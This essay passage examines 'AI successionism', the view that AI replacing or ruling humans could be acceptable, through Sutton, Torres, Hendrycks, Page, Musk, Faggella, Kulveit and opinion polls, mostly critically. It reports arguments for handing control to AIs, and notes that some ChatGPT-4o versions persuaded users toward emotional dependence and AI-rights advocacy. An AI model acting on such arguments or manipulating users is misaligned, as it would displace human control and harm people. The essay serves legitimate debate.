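Patel suggested that people could treat AI as good parents treat children, by giving it sound values without planning its life. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values that everyone could agree on. Patel did not think so, but said that parents still manage to teach children to be honest and refuse to do harm. Sutton agreed with teaching general principles, without saying which, and added that it was very important for change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

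Sutton's wish for the change to be voluntary is the most significant qualification in the interview, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of what he said. If succession will happen whatever people decide, their consent can at most affect how it happens. Individuals might choose whether to augment themselves, for instance, or communities might decide how far to rely on AI. But Sutton did not say whose consent he had in mind, or what should happen if most people refused.

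He also told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. Price asked him whether he would be at peace with it if AIs decided to wipe out humanity. "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA," Sutton replied. He said that most species eventually go extinct, and that humans are the most interesting part of the universe now but might not always be. He thought humanity's end would be OK if humans really were "holding the universe back" from becoming as good as it could be.

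Landymore quotes that condition in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, but the headline goes well beyond it. Sutton expressed no hope for extinction, and he spoke openly to a national newspaper. His condition is also demanding. Humans would hold the universe back only if they prevented something of great value merely by existing, and it is hard to think how they could. It would not be enough for machines to be cleverer or more interesting than humans, because the universe has room for both.

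Still, Price had asked about machines killing everyone, and Sutton did not reject that outright. Few of those killed would have consented, so accepting this even conditionally is hard to reconcile with his statement to Patel that change should be voluntary. Sutton predicts that machines will surpass humans and take the leading role from them, and he would accept replacement under a condition that may never hold.

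### Sutton and Shannon

Sutton does not appear to have ever quoted Shannon's remark. In the Sequoia interview he mentions Moravec only for "Moravec's paradox", the observation that chess and mathematics are easier for computers than seeing and moving.

Shannon asked whether machines would replace people and said he did not know. Sutton thinks succession is inevitable and wants people to prepare for it. Shannon told Horgan in 1989 that machines would not take over "so long as we build them", whereas Sutton expects AIs to design other AIs and considers this one reason for pride.

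## Critics who see disregard for human survival, and the replies to them

Betty Shannon said that some people got very angry when her husband said he was rooting for the machines, but she did not say why. Today's critics of successionism explain their anger at length. They object that a few people would accept the end of everyone else, naming Moravec, Sutton and several technology executives. None of them appears to mention Shannon. The philosopher Émile Torres ends the Truthdig article *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* by urging readers to find out who is "rooting for our side", but the expression is common and nothing suggests that it alludes to Shannon.

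### Consent

Torres spent ten years in the movement they now criticize, as they recount in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026). The movement is a group of overlapping philosophies, including transhumanism and longtermism, whose followers hope humans will become or create something greater. Torres's most direct objection is that hardly anyone has agreed to this. Others who favor human extinction, such as philosophers who think life contains too much suffering, mostly insist that it be voluntary, but someone who sees rule by machines as the next step in evolution can accept a violent takeover.

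Torres also thinks that the usual name for the view, "AI successionism", hides how many people share it. The statistician Olle Häggström and the journalist Sigal Samuel have both written about AI successionism, meaning the replacement of humans by wholly new AI systems. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres points to a second group, who want humans to become the successors themselves by enhancing their bodies or uploading their minds. Many in this group strongly object to being replaced by machines unrelated to them. Torres calls both positions pro-extinctionism because in both, something else replaces the biological species.

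The distinction matters more for consent than Torres allows. People who choose to upload themselves have at least agreed to it, and if everyone did so, the species could end without anyone being forced. But some people might refuse, and it is unclear what would happen to them. Torres calls the hope that they could live on beside their successors the "coexistence view", and finds it implausible because ordinary humans would be useless to the new beings and would use up resources. Torres is too confident about this. Humans have driven many species to extinction for land, but they also protect some at considerable expense, and enhanced people would at first have ordinary parents and friends. Still, those who refused would be subordinate to more powerful beings and dependent on their goodwill, and they would not have consented to that either.

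Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, is more worried about people who mean well. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he argues that total utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the greatest sum of wellbeing, no matter who enjoys it, could lead its followers to give up on humanity. If AI systems could feel pleasure, and got more of it than humans do from the same resources, every transfer of resources from humans to AIs would increase the total, which would be greatest when humans had nothing left. The philosopher Derek Shiller has accepted a conclusion of this kind. In a passage that Truthdig quotes, he argues that if people can create artificial creatures with better lives, "we should engineer our extinction" to free the planet's resources for them.

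The same reasoning can justify a gamble. If a human future is worth 1, a future of happy AIs is worth N, and the probability that the AIs feel anything is p, then replacing humans has the higher expected value whenever

p × N > 1.

With N at a million, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the machines are conscious would be more than enough.

Utilitarians can reply with a compromise proposed by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, whose work Hendrycks criticizes. Digital minds would get 99.99 percent of resources and humans the remaining 0.01 percent. A utilitarian would give up one part in ten thousand of the best possible outcome, and in a vastly richer economy the human share could still make everyone wealthy. A utilitarian can add that an AI that escaped human control might pursue goals that produce no happiness at all. Finding the conclusions of impartiality repugnant is also not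 enough to refute it, since slave owners found some of them repugnant too.

Hendrycks answers that the compromise leaves humans in a "terrarium", and that utilitarians who had to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose the AIs. He imagines the public voting to keep humans in control, and utilitarians at an AI company releasing a powerful system anyway because they think the vote would prevent too much future happiness. This is his best point, because utilitarians have only indirect reasons to respect such a vote. One of them, Matthew Adelstein, has already argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. They may be, but being right about morality does not give anyone the authority to rule.

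Hendrycks is less convincing about the people who work at the companies. Much of his evidence is their connections to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of it is about who shared a house with or married whom. He concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction.

A successionist can reply that people never consent to the largest changes. Nobody held a vote on industrialization, and a permanent ban on superintelligence would also be imposed on people not yet born. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who wants scientists to have time to make superintelligence safe before anyone builds it, makes a similar complaint. In a letter that Torres quotes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), he writes that a permanent ban would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". This is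 a reasonable argument against banning superintelligence forever, but it does not support letting humanity die out, because extinction, unlike a ban, cannot be reversed.

### The charge of speciesism

Some successionists think their critics are the ones with a moral failing. In 2015, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. Page's words are known only secondhand, from Musk and from the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two argue. Page reportedly called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and thought things would almost certainly go well if people let digital minds be free. He said Musk was treating some forms of life as inferior just because they were based on silicon instead of carbon. Jacobin's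 *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) adds that Page reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense".

The term "speciesism" comes from the debate over animals, where it means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Opponents of speciesism ask farmers to stop killing pigs, but they don't ask farmers to give up their own lives and land to them. Page's charge would be fair against someone who let a conscious machine suffer because it was only a machine. But people can give a machine's interests full weight and still refuse to be replaced by it.

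Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible, makes a different argument. In an interview that Truthdig quotes, he said people are genetically inclined to favor their own group, from the family up to "team human", but no team is guaranteed always to win. He thought humans were badly adapted to life on other planets, so some other form of life would "take to the stars". He may be right about space travel, but robots could settle other planets without removing humans from Earth.

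Critics also defend partiality directly. Samuel argues in Vox that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us." Hendrycks recommends a theory called Eigenism, on which people should give more weight to the wellbeing of those they are more closely connected to, as parents do with their children. This is risky as a general rule, because people have often felt most connected to their own race or nation and treated outsiders badly. A weaker principle is enough here, that people may favor those close to them but may not mistreat others for their sake. Parents may save their own child first from a fire, but they may not set fire to the neighbors' house to keep their child warm. Humans may likewise put their own survival first, but they may not mistreat machines that can suffer.

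On October 5, 2026, Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. Musk had long seemed to be the obvious defender of humanity in this dispute, and in 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the 2026 post terrifying and said that the "richest man in the world is ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball of OpenAI also took Musk to mean that humanity was building a successor species.

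The post does not say that humans should disappear. A real bootloader stays on the disk after the computer has started, so the image suggests a loss of control more than extinction. Musk may also have been accepting a fate he had long feared and hoping that humans, if they are only a bootloader, can at least do the job well. Torres had argued in Truthdig that Musk was never worried about humans being replaced, only about what would replace them, since his company Neuralink makes brain implants with the aim of merging people with AI. If Torres is right, Musk did not change sides in 2026, because he and Page had disagreed less than it seemed. None of these readings is certain, but Marcus had some reason for alarm, because Musk described success for humanity entirely in terms of what superintelligence would do and left out what would happen to the humans.

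### Whether the successors would be worth having

How much the successors' nature matters depends on why extinction would be bad. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes "equivalence" views from "further-loss" views. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of how it happens, for example because billions of people suffer and die, so even wonderful successors would not make it acceptable to kill everyone. On a further-loss view, extinction is also bad because of the good things that would never exist. Successors could make up for some of that loss if their lives were good.

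Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, relies on this possibility. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium in New York on the idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. Samuel attended and described it for Vox. Faggella told the audience that consciousness might be the most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame, and humanity to the torch now carrying it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have kinds of experience humans cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't people let it?

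Faggella's position is more demanding than Sutton's, because a machine that felt nothing would not be worthy however intelligent it was. Faggella also concedes a good deal to critics such as Alexander, who argued in his 2024 essay "Should the Future Be Human?" that AI systems able to defeat humanity might not be conscious or separate individuals, and might have no interest in art or philosophy. Both agree that a universe full of clever but unconscious machines would be a disaster. Faggella answers that people should not build such machines, but this is only useful if people can tell whether a machine is conscious.

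Researchers currently have no accepted test for consciousness, and a language model trained on human writing can describe joy or grief whether or not it feels anything. Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, adds that a machine can get much better at persuading people without making any progress in moral philosophy. He notes that some versions of ChatGPT-4o already persuaded users to depend on them emotionally and to argue for AI rights. A superintelligence would presumably be far better at seeming worthy, so people's willingness to hand over the world to it would be poor evidence that they should.

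Not everyone at the symposium kept to Faggella's condition. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. This view keeps very little of Moravec's idea of descent by culture. A library also preserves human text, but nobody thinks it would adequately replace its readers.

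Kulveit, an AI safety researcher in Prague, accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then relying on the much bolder claim that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them would be good. He accepts that a wiser humanity might choose to hand over control after long reflection, but thinks people today are nowhere near that point.

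Someone who cares mainly about the successors has a very strong reason to be patient, though a successionist might object that waiting would delay an enormous amount of happiness. If worthy successors could flourish for a billion years, waiting a thousand years to get them right would lose one millionth of that future. Hurrying would lose ten thousand times as much, on average, if it raised the chance of unworthy successors by just 1 percentage point.

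### Explaining why people believe it

Most of Kulveit's essay is about why successionism spreads, whether or not it is true. People who build AI usually know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, yet they want to think of themselves as good. They may also dread extinction, feel sad about becoming obsolete, or want to be on the winning side of history. Kulveit argues that this distress makes people receptive to any story that relieves it. Successionism relieves it very well because it presents the end of humanity as noble or unavoidable and the people bringing it about as heroes. It also draws on ideas that many people already respect, such as the fight against prejudice and parents' love for their children.

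This explanation is plausible as psychology, but it cannot show that successionism is false. A patient may believe in a treatment because the alternative is unbearable, but someone has to study the treatment to find out whether it works. Likewise, Sutton's premise that nobody controls the world is true or false regardless of how he feels about AI. Kulveit says that he is setting aside whether the view is true, and he puts his arguments against it in an appendix.

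The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that it is bad form to psychologize opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the spread of beliefs in doom, and had notes on the subject. Successionists also psychologize their opponents. In remarks that Slashdot reprints from David Price's essay, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier described a feeling among AI researchers that people who favor humans over AI have caught a "mind virus".

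Kulveit's account is more useful for judging how far the view's popularity is evidence for it. Widespread belief in succession at AI laboratories would be much weaker evidence if people there had a strong emotional need to believe it, though an outsider might take it as the considered opinion of experts. Kulveit predicts that the pressure to believe grows as powerful AI gets nearer and is greatest among people close to its development. Surveys could test this prediction. Moravec does not fit the pattern well, since he was already cheerful about succession in the 1980s. But Kulveit is explaining why an idea spreads, which may have little to do with why someone first thought of it.

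### How common the view is

Nobody has good figures on how many AI researchers would accept human extinction. The best-known surveys have asked them how likely it is, not whether they would mind. Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has estimated that about 5 percent of AI professionals would accept extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and that about another 10 percent would accept it because AI will be morally superior. Hendrycks relies on these numbers, but they are one well-connected person's impressions.

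Observers disagree about how common the view is. Price called it niche, but Lanier told him that AI researchers regularly talked this way at dinners and parties. Samuel says that it is not a fringe view and that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came to Faggella's symposium. But attending does not mean agreeing, and Faggella told a dissenting speaker there that this was "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with him. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80,000 Hours, 2026), Sun recalls a man at a conference who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge after superintelligence arrived, but she does not think most people in the field agree with him. It seems to be a minority view, though one that newcomers to these circles will meet fairly soon. Some who hold it may also keep quiet. An xAI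 employee, Michael Druggan, announced that he had lost his job over posts about his "stance on AI philosophy".

Teslo has the impression that many people in San Francisco regard yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Humans would then be subordinate to the AI rather than replaced by it, and some of these people accept that mainly because they fear extinction.

The evidence about the public is better. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a survey in which the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies describe as success.

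| Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|
| A world without work | 65% against, 20% in favor, 15% unsure |
| Who makes major decisions | 68% want humans to make all of them |
| A future run by AI | 67% view it negatively |
| Legal rights for AI | 72% opposed |
| Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% reject it |
| A button to stop AI from advancing | 58% would push it |
| Superintelligent AI agents | 45% want none to exist |

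The wording of such questions can make a large difference. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favors new technology, criticized an earlier Blue Rose survey for asking people to choose between helping workers and letting technology companies profit while eliminating jobs. ITIF was right that this question invites one answer. It also complained that Blue Rose had played down a more balanced result, in which 44 percent were optimistic about AI's future and 41 percent pessimistic. But 69 percent in that survey thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, so many people evidently distinguish AI in general from machines far more intelligent than themselves.

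The newer figures contradict Torres's claim that approximately all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by superintelligence, since 41 percent of the Americans in the survey did not reject living in a world run by it. At least 14 percent rejected such a world but did not want to prevent all superintelligent AI from existing, which suggests that some people would accept AI that surpasses humans as long as it does not rule them. None of the results that Teslo reports is about human extinction, but people who do not want machines to take their jobs are unlikely to be more willing to let machines replace humans entirely.
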